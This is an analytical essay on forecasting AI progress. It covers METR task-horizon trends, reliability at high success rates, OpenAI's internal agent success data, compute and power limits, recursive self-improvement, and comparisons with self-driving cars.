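In November 2026, the organisation published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

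The models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had earlier found a related pattern, in which the measures on which it detected faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check an answer, so developers can train a model by trial and reward.

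A second way of estimating the horizon's growth gives a similar rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on it correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 14 points a year and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. This is weak confirmation, because the index, like the horizon, is based on benchmarks.

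### What a hundredfold improvement takes

A hundredfold improvement is log₂100, or 6.6, doublings. The time it takes depends almost entirely on which trend one applies:

| Improvement | Doublings | At 20 months each | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 11.1 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 16.6 years | 5.8 years | 3.3 years |

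For a car, a hundredfold longer horizon means a hundredfold lower failure rate, because the car is doing the same work for longer. The improvement is smaller for software. On METR's curve with β at 0.6, a hundredfold longer horizon divides the odds of failure on a given task by e^(0.6 × 6.64), or about 54, so an agent that now completes a task half the time would complete it 98 percent of the time. If the agent failed at a constant rate as it worked, like the car, it would succeed 99.3 percent of the time.

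This matters because few uses can accept failure half the time. The next table starts from a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and calculates how short a task must be to reach a higher success rate:

| Required success | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds | 83 seconds |

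Nobody has measured the values in the last two rows. METR explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, which are very similar to each other. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that without data at 95 or 99 percent, we don't know that those curves will keep rising. He is right that the evidence stops at 80 percent. A forecast of when an AI system can do something unsupervised therefore has to extrapolate to both a later date and a success rate outside the data.

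An average can also make a system seem less useful than it is. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who can recognise the first group in advance gets reliable work from a system with an average success rate of about 50 percent. Waymo took a similar approach by starting on wide, dry suburban roads. Both depend on how well people can predict which situations the system will handle.

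### From test tasks to work inside a laboratory

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the human completion times were skilled but new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. One is that very few tasks are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake can ruin the result. Driving is much more punishing than these tasks.

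In 2026 OpenAI published data on real tasks, namely those its researchers gave to coding agents (models that can run programs and carry out many steps by themselves). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents succeeded without help:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
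| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows come from drawing METR's type of curve through each month's two success rates, not from OpenAI. The tasks are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

On this rough calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months. This suggests that AI has been improving at software tasks much faster than Tesla's system has at driving, and that easy benchmarks are not the only reason for the difference. However, the horizon in METR's November results was far shorter than a working week.

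The 80 percent horizon hardly moved, because success rose most on the longer tasks and the curve became flatter. This result is fragile, though, because changing each October figure by one percentage point can move the 16-minute estimate to anywhere between 9 and 25 minutes. iXBT also reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more of the same data. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. A constant gap, even of 40 times, would delay a forecast by only 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at four months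 per doubling, but if the gap keeps widening, the forecast uses the wrong growth rate. Four months of data can't show whether the gap will keep widening, which is the most important thing to watch in later releases.

The success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon doesn't show this variation, and the slowest of the three will tend to delay a project that needs them all.

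METR has tried a measure based on money that doesn't require a pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The agents were cost-effective for small improvements but fell behind people as the budget grew. They started from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times, so few easy gains remained.

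### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. How long that can continue depends on money, chips, electricity and data.

Rising spending is the largest contributor to compute growth. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a run that costs $200 million now would cost $105 billion in five years. At the slower rate of 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found, it would cost $16 billion. Which rate holds depends on investors' confidence, which formulas fitted to past compute don't include.

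Running finished models also takes a growing share of the budget. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year. This spending shows how much the company values the agents, but the chips that run them aren't available for training.

The supply of AI chips has grown quickly, though not as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Peak capacity of all AI chips sold rose 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. If the largest run used 1 percent of a year's total capacity, and both growth rates continued, the largest run would need all of the capacity after about seven years. The 1 percent figure is a guess, but any plausible starting share leads to a limit within a decade or so.

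Longer training runs can make up the difference for only a few years. The length of runs has grown 1.53 times a year since 2018. At that rate, runs that start at three months would take more than two years after five years of growth. By then, a developer could finish sooner by waiting for better chips before starting.

The number of chips in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, a rate that multiplies it by 14 in five years. Unless each chip uses less power, electricity use has to grow at least as fast, and power stations and grid connections take years to build. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is 400 times the estimated compute for Grok 4 in July 2025. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs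 would reach that size in the spring of 2029, so on these figures the trend would meet a physical limit within a few years.

The scaling exponents that Waymo's researchers found can be used to estimate roughly how much driving data future models will need. If a company increased training compute fivefold a year, it would need about twice as many examples each year (5^0.44 ≈ 2). Starting from Waymo's 447,000 hours, it would need about 15 million hours after five years. Waymo's fleet, at its pace in early 2026 and an average speed of 12.5 mph, drives about 16 million hours a year, so the total number of hours probably won't limit Waymo. A shortage of rare events could, and so could a shortage of recordings of human drivers, because the fleet now mostly records its own software driving.

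The software horizon may grow more slowly if growth in its inputs slows. Compute doubled about every 5.2 months while the horizon doubled about every four months, or 1.3 doublings of the horizon for each doubling of compute. If budgets and run lengths stopped growing, and compute rose only with chip performance per dollar, by a factor of 1.49 a year, compute would double every 21 months. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 16 months, and a hundredfold increase would take nearly nine years instead of a little over two.

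Like the chess regression, that calculation attributes to compute the gains from everything that improved alongside it, so it probably overstates the slowdown. Methods wouldn't stop improving if budgets stopped growing. But it would be wrong to assume that they would improve at their old pace, because many of the largest gains in method have depended on scale, and researchers need compute to test new ideas.

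Growth could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more.) METR ruled out extra computing power as the source of the speed-up and attributed about 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

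If that is right, a forecast based only on compute underestimates the pace of progress. Outsiders can't check the claim, however, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding of no visible bottleneck, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

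### Driving as a precedent

Some people with experience of self-driving cars expect the same long delay elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver assistance until 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress is a "march of nines", in which each nine of reliability (90 percent, then 99, then 99.9) takes about the same amount of work. He recalled that his team gained two or three nines in about five years. He put general AI about a decade away.

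Each nine is a tenfold reduction in failures, or 3.3 doublings. Two or three nines in five years would therefore mean a doubling every six to nine months, much faster than the 20 months in METR's data. Nobody measured those nines, so the difference may mean little. Karpathy's rule doesn't contradict METR's trend, because a constant amount of work per nine is exponential improvement. The rule is also a reminder of how many doublings remain after a good demonstration.

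In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the delay mostly to factors outside the software. They argue that organisations, habits and laws change slowly, and that where mistakes are dangerous, developers can expand only as they gather experience from limited use. Self-driving cars fit this description well. Waymo took more than three years to go from its first public driverless service in Phoenix to one open to everyone in San Francisco. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues similarly that, in office work, a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

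Others think driving is a poor guide to software. A company can release a new model to millions of users on the same day, without building or licensing a fleet. Programmers can also discard a failed attempt, whereas a collision can't be undone. Suppose a person needs T hours for a task, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes v hours. If the person redoes every failure, the expected time is v + (1 − p)T, so the agent saves time whenever p exceeds v/T. With a four-hour task and a half-hour check, any success rate above 12.5 percent helps, while a taxi that finished even 46 percent of its trips would be worthless.

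The same formula shows where the argument fails. If checking takes three hours, the agent has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time. If the check misses some errors, the harm they do matters more than the time saved. Karpathy made this objection himself, arguing that a mistake in production software, such as one that leaks personal data, can be as unacceptable as one on the road. Driving therefore seems a good precedent for software that acts without review where mistakes do serious harm. It seems a bad one for drafts and experiments that someone can test easily, and AI research includes many tasks of both kinds.

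People who expect rapid change rely heavily on the software trend. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The original scenario had AI systems completing several-month software tasks by late 2026. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times too high for real research work at 80 percent success. The project's members had warned that real tasks might be much harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, and they have since revised their forecasts. Their predictions of benchmark growth have held up better than their predictions of what the systems would do in practice.

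Surveys give later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. People with strong forecasting records gave 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts underestimate progress.

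Its definition partly explains why its forecast is later than the faster ones. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so the date depends on the area where AI improves most slowly. METR likewise expects the timing of automation to depend on the last skills AI systems acquire, and it had hardly any data on areas where horizons are still short.
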